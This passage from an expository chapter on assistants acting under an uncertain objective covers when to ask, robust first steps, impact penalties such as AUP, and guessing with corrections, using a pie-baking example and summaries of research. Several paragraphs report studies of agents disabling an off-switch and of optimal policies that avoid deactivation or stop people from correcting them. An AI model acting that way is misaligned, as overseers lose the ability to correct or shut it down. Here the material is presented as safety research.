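To make these calculations, the robot needs predictions from planning about which situations it will face and what it will do in them. In a separate learning phase, it doesn't have those predictions. It can tell that it is unsure about both dinner times and hiding places, but not that only dinner is likely to come up. Designers could give it a list of likely situations, but they would have to revise the list whenever the robot's plans changed.

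Shah says that if the robot later learned that Martians were likely to land soon, it would ask Alice then. Similarly, even if the answer to a more ordinary question will probably matter next month, the robot gains little by asking today if it can ask just as easily then.

### When to ask

The best reason to ask early is that the person may not be available later. Suppose Alice is about to leave, and the pie has to go into the oven before she gets back. Asking about the filling is worth 4 now and nothing once she has left. If the robot could still reach her after three steps and correct a wrong pie, as in the original example, asking before she leaves would matter much less. The total cost would be 3, compared with 3.5 for making the crust and asking when she returns.

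The robot should also ask early when the answer could change its first step. If each pie needs a different crust and there is only enough flour for one, the answer no longer helps once the robot starts mixing.

Gulati and colleagues describe this loss with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the actions taken up to time t that depended on the missing information. After two steps on a shared crust, C is 0 and the answer can still be worth the full 4. But counting steps is a crude measure. If the robot's third step is to add apple filling, C rises to 1/3 and the bound falls to 2.67, but if the filling can't be removed, the answer is worth nothing.

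Their experiments suggest that the right time to ask depends on what information is missing. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal had lost most of its benefit by 30% of the way through the task, when it raised the chance of success by only 0.10. Learning where to find the data had a smaller benefit that faded more slowly, and one likely reason is that a model can look for a data source by itself. The chance of success was 0.46 if the models learned the source at 10%, 0.36 at 50%, 0.25 at 90% and 0.33 if they never learned it. Each figure is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.33 may be noise.

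Models that could choose when to ask questions tended to ask late. Gulati and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 simulated office tasks and let them ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

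Slow replies are another reason to ask early. Suppose Alice is at the office and takes three steps to answer a message. If the robot asks first and makes the crust while it waits, the total penalty is 3.5. If it makes the crust first and then asks, the reply arrives at step 5 and the pie is ready at step 7. The total is then 4.5, no better than if the robot had asked first and stood idle until she answered.

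Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, turned this into a planning problem. Their robot chooses a question q together with a transient policy π, which is what it will do until the reply arrives. The value of the pair is

Q(q, π) = −cost(q) + E[reward while waiting] + E[V(s′, b′)]

where s′ is the state of the work when the reply arrives, b′ is the belief after reading it, and later rewards count for less. The robot has to choose q and π together because an answer about the filling is little use if the filling has already gone in, and the best work to do in the meantime depends on what it has asked.

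They tested the method on a simulated robot that builds a machine from three components, choosing one of three types for each. Each component took two steps to configure, and the choice was final. The robot lost 0.2 for every step until it finished. It could ask one question about which type the user wanted for one component. Asking carried no penalty of its own, but the reply took two steps.

The researchers compared four strategies over 180 trials:

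- Planning the question and the interim work together gave the best results. The robot asked about a component it was unsure of and configured the ones it was surer of while it waited.
- Keeping to the original plan and asking the most useful question that fitted it came second.
- Never asking came third.
- Asking and then waiting idle for the reply did worst.

The last result is consistent with the proof that a free answer cannot hurt, because only the question was free. Each of the two idle steps carried a penalty of 0.2, and with a discount factor of 0.9, together they also reduced the value of the finished machine by 19%. These losses exceeded the value of the answer.

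Waiting to ask makes sense when the robot might find out the answer anyway, for example by seeing Alice come into the kitchen and start peeling apples. If she is at home and replies at once, the robot loses nothing by making the crust before it asks. If she will have revealed her choice by then with probability r, waiting reduces the expected penalty for asking by r × 1.

The decision is harder when replies are slow. Suppose again that a reply takes three steps, and that with probability r the robot learns the filling some other way just as it finishes the crust. If it asks at the start, the expected cost is 3r + 3.5(1 − r). If it finishes the crust before deciding whether to ask, the expected cost is 2r + 4.5(1 − r). Waiting has the lower expected cost only if r is above 0.5.

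The same threshold applies if the question might become moot. The robot might open the cupboard after making the crust and find that apples are the only fruit in the house. If it thinks this is more likely than not, it should wait before messaging Alice. It could do even better by looking in the cupboard before it starts on the crust.

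## Acting robustly first: steps that suit every candidate objective

A robot that can't yet reach Alice can still make progress if part of the work is the same whatever she wants. To find that work, it needs a way to test whether a step is robust.

Let Q_θ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then doing whatever is best for objective θ. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. A step can then be robust in three different senses:

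| Sense | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal under every objective | Q_θ(s, a) ≥ Q_θ(s, a′) for every θ and every other action a′ | making the crust |
| Harmless under every objective | Q_θ(s, a) ≥ Q_θ(s, ∅) for every θ | wiping the counter |
| Good on average | Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a) > Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, ∅) | peeling apples |

Wiping the counter is no worse than standing idle, but it isn't optimal if the robot could be making the crust. Peeling apples is a gamble. Suppose the crust is ready and the robot has one idle step before Alice gets home. Peeling saves 0.5 if she wants apple and spoils fruit worth 0.5 if she doesn't. If the probability that she wants apple is 0.6, peeling gains 0.1 on average.

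An action that is optimal under every objective is also harmless, and a harmless action is never worse on average than doing nothing. Only the comparison of averages depends on the robot's probabilities. If the true chance of apple is 0.4, peeling is a mistake, but making the crust still isn't.

An action that is optimal under every objective can still be the wrong thing to do first, because Q_θ is the value for a robot that knows θ from then on. If Alice is about to leave the house, the robot has to ask her before it makes the crust. The robot also has to avoid finishing work that will spoil before the answer arrives. Suppose a crust dries out if it sits for a step. A robot that knew the filling would start on the crust immediately, but a robot that has to wait three steps for Alice should start one step later, so that the crust is ready when she answers.

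### Finding the shared opening

The robot can look for robust steps by planning for each pie separately, as if it knew that Alice wanted that one:

1. For each θ, list every action that is optimal in the current state.
2. Take an action that appears on all the lists.
3. Repeat from the new state until the lists have nothing in common.

The lists need to include plans that tie. A cherry pie takes the same time whether the robot pits the cherries before or after making the crust. If the planner returned only one cherry plan, that plan might start with the pitting, and the robot would miss that starting with the crust is equally good.

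When the counter is empty, making the crust is on all three lists. Once the crust is ready, the lists contain only work on different fruit, so they no longer share a step.

The method requires solving one ordinary planning problem for each candidate objective. That is easy for three possible pies but impossible for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the Minecraft game, where an assistant would have to compare a sample of plans.

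### A plan with branches

The shared opening is the first part of a conditional plan, which splits into three branches when Alice names a filling.

A two-phase learner can't plan to ask about the filling later, which can lead it to choose the wrong crust. Suppose the robot could make a special apple crust that raises the value of an apple pie from 10 to 10.5 but doesn't work with any other filling. We assume that time and questions carry no penalty and that the robot has only one chance to make a pie. An acting module that expects to learn nothing more will bake apple with either crust, so it chooses the special crust, worth 0.6 × 10.5 = 6.3, over a plain one, worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that expects an answer values the plain crust at 10, because it can then make whichever pie Alice names.

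### When the objective arrives later

Turner and colleagues call this kind of problem a delayed specification assistance game. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, and at a random step the human fully reveals the true one. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about it and can't affect when the human reveals it. In one of their examples, an Uber driver without a passenger can drive to a spot from which they can quickly reach many likely passengers.

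After the answer, the assistant should simply follow the best policy for the true objective. The problem is therefore to choose a prefix policy π, which is what it does before then. Their main theorem splits the value of π into two parts. It uses R̄(s), the average reward of state s over all the candidate objectives, and a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the most reward the assistant could collect from state s onward if R were the true objective, and the expectation is over the candidates. Subtracting R(s) removes the current step, which the assistant can no longer influence. POWER therefore measures how well the assistant could do from s, on average, if it were told the objective. The theorem is

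value of π = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γⁱ · R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(s_t)]

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t, and the value is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The first term is the average reward the assistant collects before it can act on the answer. The second is its ability to pursue the candidate objectives from wherever it is when the answer comes.

The proof splits the total reward at step t. Before t, the assistant's behavior can't depend on the true objective, so we can replace each reward with its average, R̄. From t onward, the assistant collects V*_R(s_t), whose average over the candidates is POWER plus the current step's reward.

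Suppose the crust is ready and Alice receives a reward of 1 for every step that the right pie is on the table. Filling and baking take one step, nobody can change a filled pie, and γ is 0.9. If the robot bakes apple immediately, the value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, whenever Alice answers. If it holds the crust, it earns nothing before the answer, but the crust has a POWER of 1, compared with 0.6 for an apple pie. If Alice answers at step t, holding the crust is worth 0.9ᵗ⁺¹, which is 0.59 for step 4 and 0.53 for step 5. The robot should therefore wait if she will answer by step 4, and bake immediately if she will answer later.

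If the assistant has the same chance h of learning the objective at every step, the problem becomes much easier. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can then find an optimal prefix policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − h) · R̄(s) + h · E[V*_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − h)γ. In the pie example, R′ is 9h for the crust and 0.6 + 5.4h for the apple pie. The two are equal at h = 1/6, so the robot should hold the crust if the average wait is shorter than six steps. A fixed wait of five steps was already too long. A random wait can be longer on average because an early answer gains more than an equally late one loses. How long the robot has already waited makes no difference, because the chance of an answer at the next step is always the same.

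The theorem also implies that the assistant should consider only POWER if every state has the same average reward, and only average reward if every state has the same POWER.

Because POWER is an average, an optimal policy can abandon an unlikely objective. A half-made pie that could still become apple or blueberry but not cherry would have a POWER of 0.9, and the robot should accept losing the cherry option if it earned enough reward in the meantime. The theorem therefore supports steps that are good on average but may be harmful under some candidate objectives.

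### Keeping options open without knowing which ones matter

The theorem requires probabilities for the candidate objectives, which designers often don't have. An earlier method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), does without them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent one main reward function, which might be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions chosen at random. The agent pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary ones:

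penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary functions

The agent's reward is R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where λ sets how cautious the agent is and scale(s) is the total auxiliary value available if it does nothing for a step.

Random objectives can help because many goals depend on the same things. In the paper's example of a factory robot, breaking an expensive machine interferes with making every product that needs it, so the robot can learn to protect the machine without knowing which product the designers want. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, and five random objectives were enough to prevent the mistake.

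Turner and colleagues connected AUP to the delayed game in their 2022 paper. If the chance of learning the objective is h at every step, a prefix policy is optimal if it maximizes

R̄(sᵢ) − (h/(1 − h)) · E[V*_R(sᵢ^∅) − V*_R(sᵢ)]

with the discount factor (1 − h)γ, where sᵢ^∅ is the state the assistant would have reached by step i under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. This has the same form as AUP: a main reward minus a penalty for lost ability. It also suggests how large the penalty should be. The weight h/(1 − h) is 0.2 if the answer takes six steps on average and 1 if it takes two, so an assistant that expects an answer soon should take more care to keep its options open. But the match is only approximate, and Turner and colleagues did not show that AUP itself solves the game.

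AUP penalizes any change in ability, including an improvement. A finished crust makes every pie quicker to produce, so if the auxiliary functions rewarded pies, AUP would count making the crust as an impact and discourage it. *Conservative Agency* penalizes improvements because avoiding an imminent shutdown increases an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

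To test whether AUP keeps options open, the 2022 paper compared an AUP agent with an ordinary one in two small grid worlds. Each agent acted for ten steps without seeing the true objective. The researchers calculated how much reward each agent had earned under that objective by then and how much it could still earn. In the world with the crate, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In the other world, where the danger was bumping into a walking person, it scored higher on only 493, and the researchers were unsure why.

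They also tried an objective that rewarded reaching the goal and penalized the side effect, followed by its exact opposite. The AUP agent, which was designed to do well on the original objective, outscored the ordinary agent on it by 472 and 495 points. On the reversed objective, it fell behind by only 2 and 20 points, so it had given up very little ability to pursue that objective.

AUP can miss the loss of an option when the loss takes several steps. In one of the 2019 tests, an agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step left the agent with almost the same prospects as idling for that step, because it could still disable the switch at the second. In a worked version of this case, the penalty was 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would have given 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and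 colleagues used. To address this, they simulated several steps ahead and compared the outcomes. A kitchen robot that takes the only fruit out of the freezer also needs to look several steps ahead, because the fruit is still usable one step later.

An assistant can also preserve its own options at the person's expense. A robot trying to stay able to bake any pie might stop Alice from eating the cherries. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. The delayed game excludes part of this danger by assuming that the human's answer always arrives. A real agent might prevent people from correcting it or, as the 2022 paper notes, wander too far away for them to reach it.

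### Starting the work, then pausing

AUP makes an agent cautious about whole plans. If finishing a plan would close off options, the penalty at the end counts against starting it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, wanted an agent that would start such a plan and pause before the step that did the damage. They made two changes. The first was to count only losses:

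Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)], averaged over the candidate objectives r

The second was to leave this impact out of the reward used for planning. After planning, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a).

The pie example shows why the second change matters. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a filled pie can't be changed, and each step of delay reduces the value of what follows by 2%. Once the crust is ready, filling it with apple is worth 6 on average, and waiting a step before doing so is worth 5.88. Filling it now rules out a blueberry or cherry pie, so its impact is 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.92.

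If the penalty is part of the plan, no value of λ makes the robot start the apple pie and then stop. The pie is worth 6 − 3.92λ before discounting, so the robot bakes it without pausing when λ is below about 1.5. When λ is higher, the plan has a negative value and the robot has no reason to make the crust.

If the penalty applies only to the next action, the robot always makes the crust, because making it has no impact. It then compares 6 − 3.92λ for adding the apples with 5.88 for waiting, and waits if λ is above about 0.03.

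Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent could turn flour into dough, and dough into either a cake or avocado toast, and it couldn't undo any of these steps. It had two sources of information about the human's wishes, one that rewarded only cake and another that rewarded only toast. The desired behavior was to make the dough and stop.

Whether the agent did so depended on how it combined the two sources. The toast reward was always 1, while the researchers varied the cake reward from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the two reward functions always led the agent to make toast, because the sum left no uncertainty about the objective and so no reason to keep an option open. The researchers' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), infers candidate objectives from the behavior that each source would produce. MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely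 to let the toast reward outweigh the cake reward, but they sometimes inferred that dough was bad in itself, and then the agent did nothing.

The result also shows a practical problem with averaging losses. If one source scores pies out of 100 and another out of 10, the robot will protect the first source's favorite more carefully, even if Alice cares equally about both. The designers have to put the candidates on a common scale.

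The pausing rule also doesn't specify which question to ask, and if Alice never answers, the robot will make the crust and then wait forever. In the delayed game, by contrast, the robot bakes apple when an answer is unlikely to come soon enough.

Pausing to ask for help before an irreversible mistake need not reduce performance much in the long run. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) studies agents that avoid irreparable errors by asking for help, and proves that any algorithm that avoids such errors in its setting also has sublinear regret. This means that the algorithm's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. Such a guarantee is more informative for an assistant that works for months than for one that helps with a single evening's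 task.

### When the preparation is wasted

So far, every dessert Alice might want has needed a crust. Suppose that with probability ρ she wants a crumble, which has no crust. Throwing the crust away then wastes ingredients worth x. A crumble takes as long to make as a pie.

With probability 1 − ρ, the crust saves the same time as before, d · min(T, k). With probability ρ, it saves nothing and wastes x. The expected gain over asking first is therefore

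(1 − ρ) · d · min(T, k) − ρx

The formula applies when T is at least k, so the robot finishes the crust by the time it can reach Alice. If the robot could reach her sooner but still finished the crust before asking, a useless crust would also delay the crumble.

In the original example, d · min(T, k) is 1. With x = 2, the gain is (1 − ρ) − 2ρ = 1 − 3ρ, which is positive only if ρ is below one third. More generally, the crust is worth making if

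ρ < d · min(T, k) / (d · min(T, k) + x)

The threshold would rise to two thirds if the wasted ingredients were worth 0.5, and fall to one sixth if they were worth 5. With T and k both at 4 and x still at 2, the threshold would be one half.

The formula treats making the crust as a single decision, but the robot can do better by splitting it in two. A pie crust and a crumble topping both start with rubbing butter into flour. Adding water then turns the mixture into pastry. Suppose each part takes one step. Rubbing in the butter saves 0.5 whatever Alice wants, so it is robust in the strictest sense. Adding the water saves another 0.5 if she wants a pie. If she wants a crumble, it wastes ingredients worth 2 and cancels the 0.5 already saved.

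Adding the water is therefore worthwhile only if 0.5(1 − ρ) > 2.5ρ, or ρ < 1/6. At ρ = 0.25, making the whole crust gains 0.25 over asking first, but stopping before the water gains 0.5. A worthwhile preparation can contain a step that isn't worth taking, so the robot should check each step separately. Doing the most widely shared steps first also gives Alice more time to answer before a risky one.

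### Objectives missing from the list

The robot can calculate ρ only for desserts among its candidates. If crumble isn't one of them, adding the water looks harmless under every objective it considers, and none of the tests above will detect the problem.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues produced this failure in their kitchen example by adding pasta, which needs flour rather than dough. One source gave cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, while the other did the reverse. Both gave pasta a reward of 1. Pasta is not the best choice under either source, so an agent that considers only these two objectives should make dough.

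But the source that rewards cake might be wrong about cake, and the source that rewards toast might be wrong about toast. The true rewards would then be 0 for both and 1 for pasta, and making the dough would irreversibly use up the flour needed for the only food the person wants. Methods that considered this combination kept the flour. MIRD didn't consider it, because neither source would ever lead an agent to make pasta, so its agent made the dough. Whether making the dough was a robust step therefore depended on which candidate rewards the method considered.

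The list can also omit objectives that fall between the candidates on it. In another of their examples, an assistant is booking a flight for someone who has asked for the shortest trip but usually buys cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If the assistant's only candidate objectives were the lowest price and the shortest trip, it would keep only the $1 and $9 tickets available. But if the traveler values an hour at $1, the five-hour flight is best, with a combined cost of $7 compared with $10 for either of those tickets. The assistant should keep all four tickets available until it has asked the traveler.

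Adding more candidates protects against these mistakes, but it leaves fewer steps that suit them all. In one kitchen test, both sources indicated that the agent should make a cake. An agent that modeled each source as the truth plus random noise still did not bake one. Its belief about the value of cake had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a probability of roughly 22% that cake is bad. The agent did not bake because some of its candidate objectives penalized cakes, although neither source had suggested such an objective.

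## Guessing first: what corrections cost and teach

Once the crust is ready, the robot has no steps left that suit every pie. It can still go ahead with apple, the most likely filling, and let Alice correct it. This guess moves the work forward, and Alice's reaction gives the robot evidence about what she wants.

As before, the robot gives apple a probability of 0.6, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.1. If Alice accepts the apple pie, the probability of apple rises to 1. If she says only that it's wrong, the robot learns exactly what it would have learned by asking "Is it apple?" If she also names the filling she wanted, it learns as much as it would have from the open question.

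A guess can also bring out a preference the person would not have thought to mention. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people asked an agent to do things like buy toothpaste, and often left out details such as the brand until they saw the agent act against their preference.

### The value of acting when a correction can follow

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this effect in the value of acting. They add up what the action earns immediately and what the assistant can earn by acting again after a correction, then subtract what the correction costs the person:

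V(act) = R(b) + Σ P(y) · [R(b_y) − C(y)], summed over the corrections y the person might make

R(b) is the expected immediate reward of acting on belief b, b_y is the belief after correction y, and C(y) is the cost of giving that correction. If the person accepts the result, the second part adds nothing.

In the original cost model, the first apple pie has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, where the 2 is for four steps of delay and the 0.4 × 2 is for ingredients it might waste. With probability 0.4, Alice then corrects the robot, which subtracts 1, and it bakes a pie worth 10 after another four steps, which subtract 2. This adds 0.4 × (10 − 2 − 1) = 2.8, for a total of 6.0. An assistant that treated its first pie as final would value guessing at only 3.2, far below the 6.5 for making the crust and asking.

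Corrections also make questions less valuable. When the robot had only one chance to bake, knowing the filling in advance was worth 4. If Alice can send a wrong pie back, knowing the filling is worth only 2, because the robot guesses wrong with probability 0.4 and loses 5 when it does.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to imagine how users with different intentions would correct an answer. To save computing time, they set the probability of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely intention. This gives the correct probability for the pie, 0.4, but it would be too high if someone who wanted blueberry were happy to eat apple. They also look only one correction ahead, so they can undervalue a guess that takes two rounds to correct.

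### Help that people can ignore

If people can ignore wrong guesses at no loss, there is a limit to how many an assistant should expect to make. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, prove this for a restricted version of the hidden-goal problem called a helper action MDP. Fern and Tadepalli had published the result in 2010. The model works as follows:

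- For every action the person might take, the assistant has a matching helper action, which it performs just before the person moves.
- If the matching action is acceptable for the person's goal, the person takes it and gains a bonus of 1.
- If it isn't, the person ignores the help, loses nothing, and takes an acceptable action instead. The assistant sees which one.

Suppose Alice is baking the pie herself and the robot hands her a bowl of fruit. If it is the right fruit, she saves a trip to the fridge. If not, she fetches the fruit she wants, and the robot sees what she picks. Opening doors for someone and suggesting folders on a computer also fit the model.

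An assistant that knew the goal would offer useful help at every step, so the regret is the number of offers the person turns down or misses.

Fern and colleagues analyze a simple guessing rule. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far. For each possible offer, it adds up the initial probabilities of the listed goals under which the person would accept it. It then makes the offer with the highest total, without considering what the offer might reveal.

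### Why each miss halves the possibilities

The theorem is that the expected number of misses is at most the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. The proof tracks M, the total initial probability of the goals still on the list, which starts at 1.

1. Suppose the assistant offers help with action a, and the person turns it down and takes action a* instead. The person would have accepted a if it suited their goal. The goals that remain are therefore ones that accept a* and do not accept a.
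2. Let A be the total probability of the listed goals that accept a, and A* the total for a*. The assistant picked the offer with the highest total, so A is at least as large as A*.
3. If A is at least half of M, removing the goals that accept a leaves at most half of M. If A is less than half of M, then so is A*, and only goals that accept a* can remain. Either way, at least half of M is gone.
4. After n misses, M is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always still on the list, so its initial probability P(g) is also at most 1/2ⁿ. Rearranging gives n ≤ log₂(1/P(g)).
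5. Averaging this limit over all the goals gives Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g)), which is the entropy.

For Alice's fruit, the entropy is 1.30 bits, so the theorem allows about 1.3 misses on average. The actual average is 0.4, because the robot offers apples, which is a miss with probability 0.4, and then sees what she takes. The bound is loose here because it assumes that a miss removes only half the probability, while a miss here shows the robot which fruit she wants.

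The bound is more impressive when there are many goals. With a million equally likely folders, it allows at most 20 misses, however long the task. But it can also be too weak to help. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game were equally likely, the entropy would be about 1,329 bits, so the bound would allow about 1,329 misses in a building area that holds only 1,100 blocks. For the bound to be useful there, some houses must be much more likely than others.

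No rule can keep the number of misses near zero in every case. Fern and colleagues describe a person walking through a series of forks, where each route leads to a different destination and all destinations are equally likely. Whichever door the assistant opens at a fork, it is wrong half the time. With eight destinations there are three forks, so any assistant averages 1.5 misses, compared with an upper bound of 3. In general, the example gives a lower bound on average misses of half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. It is not known whether some rule can always close the gap between the two bounds.

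Fern and colleagues prove that the simple rule is optimal if each goal has only one acceptable action in each state. The person then does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant learns the same amount from every guess and may as well make the one most likely to succeed. If several actions are acceptable, an offer can influence which one the person takes, and therefore what the assistant learns.

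Fern and colleagues also tested practical versions of this approach. Twelve graduate students walked through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while an assistant opened doors. The assistant reduced the number of actions they needed by 51% to 55%, depending on how it chose which doors to open. Opening doors at random would have reduced the number by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%.

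To test whether an assistant could learn from ignored suggestions, researchers replayed 810 real requests to open or save a file on a computer. A simulated user followed the assistant's folder suggestions when they shortened the route. The user needed an average of 1.32 clicks when the assistant kept its first three suggestions, and 1.23 when it updated them each time the user went elsewhere.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

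The theorem assumes that wrong help is harmless. If each wrong guess causes the person a loss, the expected total loss is at most that loss times the entropy, provided the person can carry on afterward. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a related bound for an assistant that commits to a single goal at each step. Its expected regret is at least the probability of choosing a wrong goal times the smallest possible loss, and at most that probability times the largest. If a wrong guess caused a loss of 3 when Alice wanted blueberry and 8 when she wanted cherry, the bounds would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The exact expected regret is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7.

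A wrong guess can also make the right goal unreachable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a game with locked doors. One picks a goal at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is, and follows the best plan for that goal. The other chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the best plan for the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable, the second assistant keeps both reachable. But it failed in a problem where its beliefs about the goal were inaccurate, while the assistant that picked at random sometimes helped.

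Designers can make the assumption that help is harmless more realistic by limiting what the assistant may do. In a simulated kitchen, Fern and colleagues let the assistant fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them into the bowl, because nobody could undo the pouring. Of the two assistants tested with this safeguard, the one more willing to act reduced the number of actions people took by 64%. The other, which tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, reduced it by 54%.

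The theorem also assumes a competent person. If Alice takes the blueberries by mistake when she wants cherries, the robot crosses cherry off its list, and step 4 of the proof fails because the true goal is no longer on the list. A safer robot would lower the probability of cherry without ruling it out. Fern and colleagues' practical assistants did this by assuming that people were more likely to take good actions than bad ones, and they still saved about half the actions when people took roundabout routes. A spoken correction can be mistaken too. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies household agents that can check a correction against their surroundings before accepting it.

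A competent person may still reveal less than the theorem requires. In the helper action model, people show the right action by taking it, but a user who only says "no" leaves the assistant to keep guessing. The mathematician James Massey studied this problem, which is the same as guessing a password. He proved that the expected number of guesses grows at least exponentially with entropy, as *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) explains. He also showed that entropy puts no general upper limit on that number, according to *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012).

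Suppose an assistant is 99% sure which file someone wants, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over a million others. The entropy is only 0.28 bits. The assistant averages 0.01 wrong guesses if the person opens the right file after a miss, but about 5,000 if the person only says "no" and the assistant keeps guessing.

With three pies the difference is small. If Alice only said "no," the robot would serve blueberry next and then cherry, and the expected loss from guessing would rise from 4.0 to 4.5. Asking her after the first "no" would lower it slightly, to 4.4, because asking loses 1, while serving blueberry without asking has a 0.25 chance of losing another 5.

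Finally, the person has to notice useful help and use it. Some participants in the door experiment kept to their usual route no matter which doors the assistant opened. An assistant that interpreted this as a rejection would rule out the correct goal.

### When a wrong pie is final, and when it is easy to fix

How hard a mistake is to correct can matter more than how likely it is. If there is time for only one pie, the value of acting loses its correction term and becomes 10p − 2. Then p must be above 0.85 for acting to beat making the crust and then asking, and above 0.75 for it to beat asking before any work.

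These figures ignore the wasted ingredients, which would raise the first threshold to 0.875. The value of the right pie now matters too. If that value is v, a guess beats robust first when

p > 1 − 1.5/v

For a wedding pie worth 100, the robot would have to be more than 98.5% sure.

Many everyday actions are just as final. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalog of ways that agents fail their users, describes a woman in Portland whose Alexa speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it to her husband's employee. A correction could improve the speaker's behavior, but the employee would still know what was in the recording.

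Now suppose mistakes are easy to fix. Alice doesn't mind correcting the robot, the fruit goes back in the fridge, and the crust is reusable. After a wrong guess, the robot repeats only the last two steps, filling and baking. The right pie takes four steps if the guess was correct and six if it wasn't, so the expected cost is

2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

Making the crust and asking costs 3.5, so guessing is better for any p. Even a guess that was certain to be wrong would cost only 3, because correcting the robot costs less than answering its question.

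If the question also has no cost, acting robustly first costs 2.5, and guessing is better only if p is above 0.5. The robot is then weighing a one-step wait for Alice against the chance of having to repeat two steps.

| Variant | Regret of a wrong guess | Regret of robust first | Guess wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Only one pie possible | 10 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
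| Easy to fix | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Easy to fix, free question | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Guessing works even better if Alice can see the work in progress. Suppose she gets home after step 3, as the robot finishes adding the apples, and objects before it bakes the pie. The robot takes the apples out and has the right pie ready after step 5, the same time as if it had waited and asked. A wrong guess causes no delay because the robot would otherwise have been idle during that step, and a right guess saves a step. Guessing is then better whenever p is above 0, even if asking carries no penalty.

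### Mistakes that nobody notices

So far, Alice has always noticed a wrong pie, but people often miss less obvious mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment with 36 people who had at least basic programming skills. A coding agent wrote short programs for them, some with a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

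The programmers found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even the advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the mistakes, compared with 17% for the beginners.

Suppose the robot is choosing a sweetener rather than a filling, with the same numbers as in the original example. Alice fails to notice a wrong sweetener 61% of the time, the same rate as the programmers, and a pie she shouldn't be eating is worth 0. A wrong guess then loses 10 if she misses it and 5 if she catches it, or about 8 on average. This raises the threshold for guessing rather than acting robustly first from 0.7 to 0.81.

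Unnoticed mistakes also make acceptance weaker evidence. If Alice always noticed, her silence would prove that the robot had guessed correctly. If she misses 61% of mistakes, Bayes' rule gives

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.61) = 0.71

so her silence raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.71. A robot that took silence as approval would stop looking for the mistake and might use the wrong sweetener every week.

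Some people notice a mistake and still don't correct it. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who leave wrong assumptions or incomplete work uncorrected. An assistant that relies on corrections should therefore point out its guesses, for example by telling Alice which sweetener it used.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people look more closely when something has just gone visibly wrong. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks right after one where the checks had failed. When they had completed a mistake-free task in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but a run of good guesses may make the next bad one harder to catch.

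### Guesses that depend on one another

A long task may require many guesses, each building on the ones before, so one wrong guess can spoil all the work that follows. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

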